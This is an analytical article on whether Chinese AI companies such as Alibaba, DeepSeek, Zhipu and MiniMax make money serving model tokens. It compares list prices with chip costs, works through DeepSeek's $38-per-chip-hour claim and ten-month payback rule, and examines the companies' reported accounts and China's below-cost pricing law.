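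For the same mix, with 95 per cent of the input coming from the cache and output making up 0.3 per cent of all tokens, Alibaba's mainland prices average $0.021 per million tokens. The next table compares this with the cost on different chips when each user receives about 100 tokens per second. The H100 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next 176B-A6B — H100 vs H200 Performance per Dollar*.

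| Chip | Cost per hour | Cost per million tokens | Share of Alibaba's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, large owner | $2.26 | $0.009 | about 40% |
| B300, rented from Runpod | $8.99 | $0.035 | about 165% |
| H200, large owner | $1.22 | $0.025 | about 120% |
| H100, large owner | $1.17 | $0.066 | about 315% |

The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed and cost almost the same per hour, but the H200's larger, faster memory alone makes each token 62 per cent cheaper. The B300 has a further advantage because it can run a 4-bit version of the model, while the older chips ran an 8-bit one.

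Whether Alibaba makes money on long agent sessions therefore depends on which chips it uses. The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, so Alibaba may have to serve many customers with older or Chinese chips. On H200s, it would lose a little money at its mainland price. However, the B300 test dates from 27 August, the day after the model's release, and better software has probably reduced the cost since then.

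#### Requests without caching

Alibaba's price leaves more room when customers send new text each time. With eight input tokens for each output token and no caching, its mainland price averages $0.149 per million tokens. Three pieces of evidence suggest that the cost is much lower:

- SemiAnalysis' *Running Qwen3.5 on B200* gives $0.038 per million tokens for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with this mix. If the cost falls in line with active parameters, Qwen3.8-Flash would cost about $0.013.
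- IntuitionLabs reports more than 16,000 tokens per second per chip for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a large system of GB300s, which use the same generation of chip as the B300. At $2.26 an hour, that is at most $0.039 per million tokens, assuming similar traffic.
- StreamLake's price for GLM-5.3-Flash averages $0.076 for this mix. If StreamLake covers its costs, Alibaba should be able to run a model with a third of the active parameters for no more than that.

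The first two figures are 9 and 26 per cent of Alibaba's price. On H200s, the cost might be 2.5 to 3 times as high, or roughly $0.03 to $0.12, still below Alibaba's price.

So Alibaba probably covers its hardware costs on ordinary requests even with older chips, and earns least on long agent sessions. This could be why it didn't change the cache-hit price when it cut the other two in August. The estimates assume busy machines and leave out the costs of staff, research and free use.

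### DeepSeek's $38 per chip-hour

On 20 October, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for customers. DeepSeek said that one cluster processed 155 trillion tokens a day and that, at off-peak prices, each chip brought in $38 an hour. That is several times the cost of renting a good chip.

An investment researcher who posts as Zephyr tried to reconstruct the figure, as described by Long, in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*. Zephyr assumed that 97 per cent of all tokens were cached input, 2 per cent fresh input and 1 per cent output. A chip could read 80,000 fresh tokens or write 16,000 tokens per second. The calculation then goes as follows:

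1. A million tokens of traffic include 20,000 fresh input tokens, which take 0.25 seconds, and 10,000 output tokens, which take 0.625 seconds. Cached tokens take almost no time.
2. One chip can therefore handle a million tokens in 0.875 seconds, or about 4.1 billion tokens an hour.
3. At off-peak prices, a million tokens of this mix cost customers $0.0119, so the chip brings in $49 an hour.

DeepSeek's live service runs at about 80 per cent of its test speed, which reduces the figure to $39. CFi.CN's *DeepSeek开源推理框架 AI降本迈入系统效率时代* (2026) gives a cache-hit rate of 96 per cent for input. With that rate and the same share of output, the method gives $38, exactly DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek's figure is therefore at least consistent with its published speeds and prices.

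Tencent Technology points out that DeepSeek calculated the $38 an hour from list prices and token volume, not actual income, and did not disclose the hardware, the running costs or how much of the traffic customers paid for. Zephyr's assumed chip cost of $1.50 to $6 an hour would be only 4 to 16 per cent of the $38, but that excludes the cost of staff, free users and storing caches for days.

DeepSeek's pricing rule is another reason to doubt that it earns $38. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the API should earn back the cost of its equipment in ten months, according to Zhou. If the equipment lasts five years, it would bring in six times its cost, or about $14 an hour for a B300 that costs $2.26 an hour. Either much of DeepSeek's traffic is unpaid, or V4.1 Flash is far more profitable than the rule requires and DeepSeek could cut prices again.

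The figure still shows how much cheaper serving has become. In February 2025, DeepSeek calculated a theoretical profit of 545 per cent on its hardware costs, which implies revenue of about $13 per chip-hour. The output price has since fallen from 16 yuan for R1 to 4 yuan off-peak, yet theoretical revenue per chip has nearly tripled. Newer chips probably explain part of the increase, and better caching and models with fewer active parameters probably explain much of the rest.

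Few other companies set prices this way. Zhou names Xiaomi as another that adds a profit to the cost of computing, storage and operations. Most others measure their costs before a launch but price the model mainly according to its place among its rivals. Xiaomi's 99 per cent price cut for cached input in May makes sense under cost-based pricing, since cached tokens need so little computing. Fuli Luo, the head of its model team, has nevertheless warned other companies "against racing to the bottom on pricing", according to The Wire China.

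### Zhipu's Chinese chips

Zhipu runs GLM-5.3-Flash on more than 100,000 Chinese chips and says their cost per token matches that of mainstream Nvidia chips. 晚点LatePost reports that the suppliers may be Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon, but Zhipu would not comment. The chips have limited memory, so Zhipu compressed both the model and its KV cache. It says performance tripled from its first attempt on the same hardware.

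The claim is hard to check because Zhipu did not say which Nvidia chip it meant. In the SemiAnalysis tests, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next cost about seven times as much per token on an H100 as on a B300, so matching an H100 would be a much smaller achievement than matching a B300.

Zhipu's costs also depend on how busy the chips are. Spread across 100,000 chips, the August free trial's 10 trillion tokens a day come to only about 1,200 tokens per second per chip, compared with nearly 12,000 for the 100 trillion a day that Zhipu had offered.

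Suppose each chip costs $1 an hour, a little less than an H100 does. The cluster would cost $2.4 million a day. At 10 trillion tokens a day, that is $0.24 per million tokens, almost three times Zhipu's mainland list price of $0.083 for the middle mix in the earlier price comparison. At 100 trillion, the cost falls to $0.024. Zhipu would need about 29 trillion tokens a day to break even. It could therefore be right about the cost at full load and still lose money on a normal day, unless it uses the spare chips for something else.

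### When chips are scarce

A shortage of chips pushes prices up even when the cost of running them is falling. If a company has idle chips, it can profit from any price above the small extra cost of using them. When all its chips are busy, serving one more customer means turning away another, so the cost of a token includes what the company could have earned from the customer it turned away.

With the agent traffic in the SemiAnalysis test, a B300 running Qwen3.8-Flash would bring in about $5.50 an hour at mainland prices. Runpod rents out the same chip for $8.99 an hour. At those rates, a cloud company such as Alibaba could earn more by renting out its chips if customers are waiting for them, even though selling tokens also covers the running costs.

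Caixin's *The AI Token Takeover in China* (2026) reported in July that demand for tokens was rising far faster than many executives had expected, and that companies were competing for computing power. According to LatePost, DeepSeek attributed its August price increase partly to scarce computing power and said low prices would eventually hurt its cash flow.

Companies can also ration access instead of raising prices. Alibaba sells a discounted coding plan with up to 90,000 requests for about 200 yuan a month. The Wire China reports that Alibaba releases only a limited number of these plans each day and that they sell out within minutes. The official price is therefore a poor guide to what the plan would cost if everyone could buy it.

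A shortage of chips makes small, efficient models more valuable because they let a company serve more customers with the chips it has. If Alibaba moved a customer from its flagship to Qwen3.8-Flash, it would free most of the computing capacity that customer had been using. It would also receive far less per token, so the move would pay off only if other customers were waiting for the capacity.

More Chinese chips would ease the shortage. DeepInfer runs on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's, so other companies can use DeepSeek's methods on either. They would still have to build some parts themselves, including the system that stores KV caches. DeepSeek also designed the current version of DeepInfer mainly for V4.1 Flash.

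## What company accounts show about profit and loss

DeepSeek keeps more than 80 per cent of its API revenue after the direct cost of serving customers, yet it makes a net loss. Alibaba's cloud business is profitable, but the division that develops Qwen lost 13.9 billion yuan in one quarter. A company can make money on every token it sells and still lose money overall, because research, training, marketing and free apps cost more than it earns from tokens.

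### Gross profit and net loss

Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, which for an API is mainly servers, electricity and data centres. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Companies spread the price of a server over the years they expect to use it, which is called depreciation. A server that costs a million yuan and is expected to last five years therefore adds 200,000 yuan a year to costs. Net profit is gross profit minus all other costs, including researchers' pay, the chips used for training, and advertising.

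According to 晚点LatePost, serving models has very high gross margins if the model is good enough to attract plenty of demand and the costs of research and buying computing power are excluded. DeepSeek's results for January to July 2026 fit that description. The company is private and publishes no accounts, so the figures come from people familiar with its finances who spoke to reporters. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* put revenue at about 475 million yuan. The margins and the net loss appear in 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, which draws on The Information and Bloomberg. The amounts in the middle three rows are calculated from those figures.

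| DeepSeek, January to July 2026 | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 475 |
| Direct costs | −263 |
| Gross profit (44.6% of revenue) | 212 |
| All other costs, net of other income | −927 |
| Net loss | −715 |

DeepSeek's API had a gross margin of 82.9 per cent, almost twice the company's overall margin. Even if all the revenue had come from the API, serving API customers would have cost only 81 million yuan. The company must have spent at least 180 million yuan, or more than two thirds of its direct costs, on something else. The most likely explanation is its free chatbot, which uses chips but earns nothing from most of its users.

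Free use also explains why DeepSeek's theoretical figures are so far above its income. In February 2025 it calculated a theoretical profit of 545 per cent, which implied revenue of about $562,000 a day, or $205 million a year. Its actual revenue for 2025 was about a tenth of the figure for the first seven months of 2026, or roughly $7 million, which is 3 or 4 per cent of what the calculation implied. Its more recent figure of $38 per chip-hour is therefore better treated as a measure of efficiency than of income.

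#### Spending on chips

DeepSeek also spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in those seven months, compared with 1.2 billion in the whole of 2025. The 11 billion is 23 times its revenue for the period, but 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) warns against subtracting this spending from revenue to calculate a loss. The spending covers both rented servers and purchased chips, and the cost of the chips will appear in the accounts gradually.

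Most of the 11 billion yuan cannot have been recorded as costs yet, since DeepSeek's total costs in the period were about 1.2 billion. If all of it had been spent on equipment with a five-year life, depreciation alone would be 2.2 billion yuan a year. Annualized revenue averaged about 800 million yuan, although it was growing fast. DeepSeek's losses could easily widen even if it continues to make a profit on every API customer.

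DeepSeek's investors can cover such losses for some time. The company raised 50 billion yuan in June and almost immediately began seeking another 50 billion. The first 50 billion would cover about 40 years of net losses at the rate of early 2026, but less than three years of infrastructure spending. Some investors told the magazine Caijing that they valued model companies more for what their models might eventually do than for current cash flow. Such investors allow a company to keep its prices low for longer than one would expect from its accounts.

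### DeepSeek's ten-month rule

Liang Wenfeng's rule for DeepSeek is that the API should earn back the cost of its equipment in ten months. If the equipment lasts five years and keeps earning at the same rate, the gross margin follows directly:

revenue ÷ depreciation = 60 months ÷ 10 months = 6

gross margin = 1 − 1/6 = 83%

The reported margin of 82.9 per cent is almost exactly what the rule would give, and it implies that equipment pays for itself in 10.3 months. The match suggests that DeepSeek did set its prices by the rule, though it may be partly chance. Electricity and buildings are also direct costs, and if they added a fifth to depreciation, the rule would give a margin of 80 per cent.

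An earlier report put DeepSeek's gross margin at "over 50 per cent", which is consistent with 82.9 per cent. But a margin only just over 50 per cent would mean a payback period of up to 30 months, longer than at 82.9 per cent. The earlier figure may have covered other months, or the whole company rather than the API.

The 83 per cent margin is correct only if a chip earns as much in its fifth year as in its first, and token prices and hardware have changed too quickly for that. If the revenue from each chip fell by a third every year, the equipment would bring in 3.1 times its cost over five years instead of six times, and the margin would be 68 per cent. The short payback period protects DeepSeek against this, because the company recovers the cost of a chip before the chip loses much of its value.

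The rule cannot apply to everything DeepSeek buys. To recover 11 billion yuan in ten months, the company would need revenue of 1.1 billion yuan a month. The Information had reported in July that revenue was running at $400 million to $500 million a year, or 230 million to 280 million yuan a month, so DeepSeek would have needed four to five times that revenue. Part of the new equipment is presumably for training and the free chatbot, and some of it may not have been in use yet.

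The reported margin also makes it doubtful that serving costs were the reason for the August price increase. If V4-Flash's margin had been 82.9 per cent in July, serving the earlier mix of 2 million fresh, 8 million cached and 1 million output tokens would have cost DeepSeek 0.71 yuan. At that cost, the August prices would have given a margin of 91 per cent off-peak and more than 95 per cent at peak hours. V4-Flash's margin may have been lower than that of the API as a whole, but it would have had to be far lower for serving costs to justify the increase. A shortage of chips and a need for cash are better explanations.

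### MiniMax and the US companies

MiniMax's gross margin was much lower, at 17.8 per cent in the first half of 2026. It had an adjusted net loss of $293 million on revenue of $117 million. Its gross profit was therefore about $21 million, and its research, marketing and other costs were roughly $314 million, or 2.7 times revenue.

Higher token prices alone would not have made MiniMax profitable. Even with a gross margin of 82.9 per cent on the same revenue, it would have lost about $217 million. To break even at that margin with the same other costs, it would have needed revenue of nearly $380 million. MiniMax's losses come mostly from developing and promoting its products, and it needs many more customers to cover those costs.

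MiniMax's 17.8 per cent covers the whole company, including its consumer chat and video apps, so it is fairer to compare it with DeepSeek's overall figure of 44.6 per cent than with DeepSeek's 82.9 per cent. MiniMax's half-price discount on its M3 model began only towards the end of the period, so it can explain little of the gap.

张 makes a similar comparison with US companies, setting DeepSeek's API margin against OpenAI's 39 per cent in the first quarter and the 63 per cent that Anthropic expects for 2026, which are also company-wide margins. DeepSeek's margin was slightly higher than OpenAI's and lower than Anthropic's forecast, despite its low prices. The US companies are much larger, however. OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in that quarter, about 80 times DeepSeek's revenue for seven months.

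### Alibaba's cloud business

Alibaba publishes quarterly accounts, and since August it has reported its AI work in two divisions. AI Cloud and Compute Services sells computing, storage and access to models, and designs chips. AI Labs and Applications develops the Qwen models and runs the Qwen chatbot app and the office assistant QwenWork. For each division, Alibaba reports adjusted EBITA, a measure of operating profit that excludes interest, tax, share-based pay and some one-off items.

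| Billion yuan | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud division: revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| Cloud division: adjusted EBITA | 5.6 | about 8.8 |
| Revenue from AI-related products | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Labs division: revenue | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Labs division: adjusted EBITA | −13.9 | perhaps −11 |
| Capital spending, whole group | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow, whole group | −44.7 | −34.5 |

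The June quarter figures come from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026) gives both divisions' revenue for the September quarter and a cloud margin of 14.5 per cent, up from 11.6 per cent in the June quarter. The capital spending figure comes from Куликова's *Выручка Alibaba превысила $40 млрд в III квартале 2026 года* (2026).

The labs division's September loss is an estimate. Everything outside e-commerce and cloud lost about 15 billion yuan in total, and the estimate assumes that the smaller items in that total were unchanged from June. SmartArena's *Alibaba zvýšila štvrťročné tržby o 10 %, cloud o 53 %* (2026) reports that the division's loss widened, apparently from a year earlier. That could be consistent with the August prediction by Alibaba's finance chief, Toby Xu, that the loss would narrow from one quarter to the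 next.

Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 53 per cent in the year to September and the division's adjusted EBITA by 121 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). Cloud profits rose despite the Qwen3.8-Flash price cut, but the model was available for only the last five weeks of the quarter, and the cut was probably too small to affect profits much. If customers used 10 trillion tokens of Qwen3.8-Flash a day in the mix described earlier, the August cut would cost Alibaba about 230 million yuan a year, or 0.1 per cent of annualised cloud revenue.

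Revenue from AI-related products rose 45 per cent from the previous quarter. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said these products made up 49 per cent of the division's recurring revenue from outside customers, CFi.CN reports. The company gave a figure of 35 per cent in August, but that was a share of all outside revenue, including one-off sales of computing equipment, so the actual increase may be less than 14 percentage points.

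Alibaba's net profit is a poor guide to whether its AI business makes money. Net profit more than tripled to 64.4 billion yuan in the September quarter, but the company earned 73.3 billion yuan from interest and investments, according to 凤凰网财经's *阿里三季度财报：净利润增213%，美国芯片新规或令云增长目标下调* (2026). Without those gains, Alibaba would have reported a loss or a very small profit, partly because it also wrote down past acquisitions and investments.

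#### Paying for the data centres

In the six months to September, Alibaba's capital spending was 118 billion yuan, more than its cloud division's revenue of 109 billion. 第一财经 reports that Alibaba attributed the September cash outflow mainly to cloud infrastructure, although advance payments from cloud customers and smaller losses on fast delivery partly offset it. The advance payments suggest that some customers were worried enough about getting capacity to pay early.

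Xu told analysts in August that servers with AI chips typically break even within three years and last for five, according to StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Over five years they would bring in about 1.7 times their cost, a margin of 40 per cent if equipment were the only expense. Executives thought payback could shorten to two to two and a half years, which would raise the margin to between 50 and 60 per cent.

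DeepSeek's target of ten months is much more ambitious than Alibaba's three years, but the two companies are measuring different things. Alibaba's estimate covers all kinds of AI servers, including those it rents out whole to customers who may sell tokens at a profit of their own. Xu may also have meant cash left after running costs, in which case Alibaba's gross revenue would be higher than this calculation implies.

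New US export controls on chips, published on 16 November, could slow the expansion. Wu said that cloud revenue growth might fall to between 30 and 45 per cent and that Alibaba might also lower its long-term target for building data centres. Alibaba kept its goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers in 2030, with a profit margin above 20 per cent.

#### What executives said about prices

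The two finance calls contained little about token prices. On 20 August, Xu credited the higher cloud margin partly to "stronger pricing power of AI-related products amid tight market supply". A week later, Alibaba cut the price of its new flash model less than a day after releasing it.

Alibaba's AI-related products include rented chips, models and applications, so their prices can move in different directions. Alibaba could charge more for chips because they were scarce, while Flash models were plentiful and Zhipu had just launched one at a lower price. In his prepared remarks in November, Wu did not mention model prices, but he said that designing chips and models together would keep lowering the cost of computing.

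### Selling models cheaply to win cloud customers

A cloud company could sell a model at or below cost because the customer also buys other services from it. A business that builds an agent on Qwen may need databases, storage and ordinary processors to run it, and buying them from Alibaba is convenient. DeepSeek has no cloud of its own, so it could not recover a loss on tokens this way.

Alibaba's Wu told analysts in August that agents increase demand for traditional cloud products and that freely available Qwen models bring in more computing customers. The company says its capital spending was high partly because it bought more ordinary processing capacity for the agents it expects customers to run.

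Alibaba could also afford a subsidy. Wu put annualised revenue from models and applications at more than 16 billion yuan in August. If Alibaba lost 20 per cent on all of it, the loss would be 3.2 billion yuan a year. At a margin of 14.5 per cent, 22 billion yuan of additional cloud sales would cover that loss. The rest of the cloud division sold about 228 billion yuan a year at the September rate, so the subsidy would pay for itself if cheap models brought in about a tenth of those sales.

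But there is little sign that Alibaba is losing money on tokens. Wu said AI-related products have significantly higher gross margins than the cloud division's average, and the company had deliberately reduced its low-margin business. Executives also told analysts that Alibaba earns similar margins on its own models and on other developers' models. If it were selling Qwen at a loss to attract customers, its margin on Qwen should be lower. These were general statements about many products, so Alibaba could still be losing money on one cheap model.

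The chip shortage also makes a subsidy less attractive, because Alibaba could rent the same chips to someone else. A subsidy makes more sense for a company with idle servers. The case for one also depends on token customers buying other services, and a developer who reaches Qwen through a marketplace such as OpenRouter may never do so.

The accounts cannot settle the matter because they leave out the figures that would be needed:

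- Alibaba does not divide AI-related revenue between tokens, rented chips and applications.
- It gives no revenue or cost for individual models.
- It does not report how much more cloud customers spend after they start using Qwen.
- It does not say what the cloud division pays the labs division for its models, or what the labs division pays for computing.

The most important figure missing from the accounts is the price the cloud division pays the labs division for Qwen models. The cloud division sells access to Qwen, while the labs division bears much of the cost of developing it. If the cloud division pays little for the models, its profit is overstated. Together, the two divisions lost 8.2 billion yuan in the June quarter and perhaps 2 billion in the September quarter. The API does not account for all of these losses, because the labs division also pays for the Qwen app, including its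 advertising and the cost of answering its users.

Alibaba's accounts show that e-commerce profit helps pay for model development that customers' token bills do not yet cover. The e-commerce division earned 38.9 billion yuan in the September quarter, up from 11.3 billion a year before, mainly because it lost less on fast delivery. MiniMax has no such business and has to raise money for model development from investors.

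### Two ways of setting a price

Zhou, drawing on LatePost's reporting, contrasts the cost-plus method of DeepSeek and Xiaomi with the more common method of pricing against rivals. The two methods affect margins differently when costs change. Suppose company A spends 1 yuan to serve a certain amount of work and charges 6 yuan, following the ten-month rule. Company B spends 3 yuan and matches A's price, so its gross margin is 50 per cent. A then develops a more efficient model that costs 0.75 yuan to serve and lowers its price to 4.50 yuan. A's margin stays at 83 per cent, but B's falls to 33 per cent if it matches the new price, even though its own model has not changed. If A's costs then halved, its price would drop to 2.25 yuan, and B would lose money on every sale if it matched that price.

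One efficient company that sets its prices at cost plus a margin can set prices for the whole market, even if it never tries to undercut anyone. Companies that base their prices on competitors' prices then have to cut their costs, accept lower margins or offer something different.

According to LatePost, Liang said in the leaked recording that DeepSeek needed only a reasonable profit, but the company has not followed this rule consistently. The September price cut fits the rule because V4.1 Flash was cheaper to run. In August, however, DeepSeek had raised the price of V4-Flash without changing the model. At the new off-peak prices and with the same traffic, DeepSeek's equipment would have paid for itself in five to six months instead of ten.

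Alibaba appears to have based its overnight price cut in August on competitors' prices. If so, the cut directly reduced Alibaba's margin and is very weak evidence of the company's costs.

### The law on selling below cost

China's Price Law forbids companies to sell below cost in order to drive out competitors or monopolise a market, except when clearing perishable, seasonal or surplus goods. The Anti-Monopoly Law also bans dominant companies from selling below cost without good reason, and presumes that a company with half the market is dominant. Alibaba had 38.1 per cent of China's AI cloud market in 2025, according to an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Alibaba cites. The price war of 2024 led to no known case against an AI developer under either law. A case over today's prices would be difficult to prove because DeepSeek's API revenue is several times its direct costs and Alibaba's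 price for Qwen3.8-Flash probably covers the hardware cost of ordinary requests. A regulator would have a stronger argument if it counted research and training as costs, but it would then have to decide how to divide a model's training cost among all the tokens the model will ever produce.
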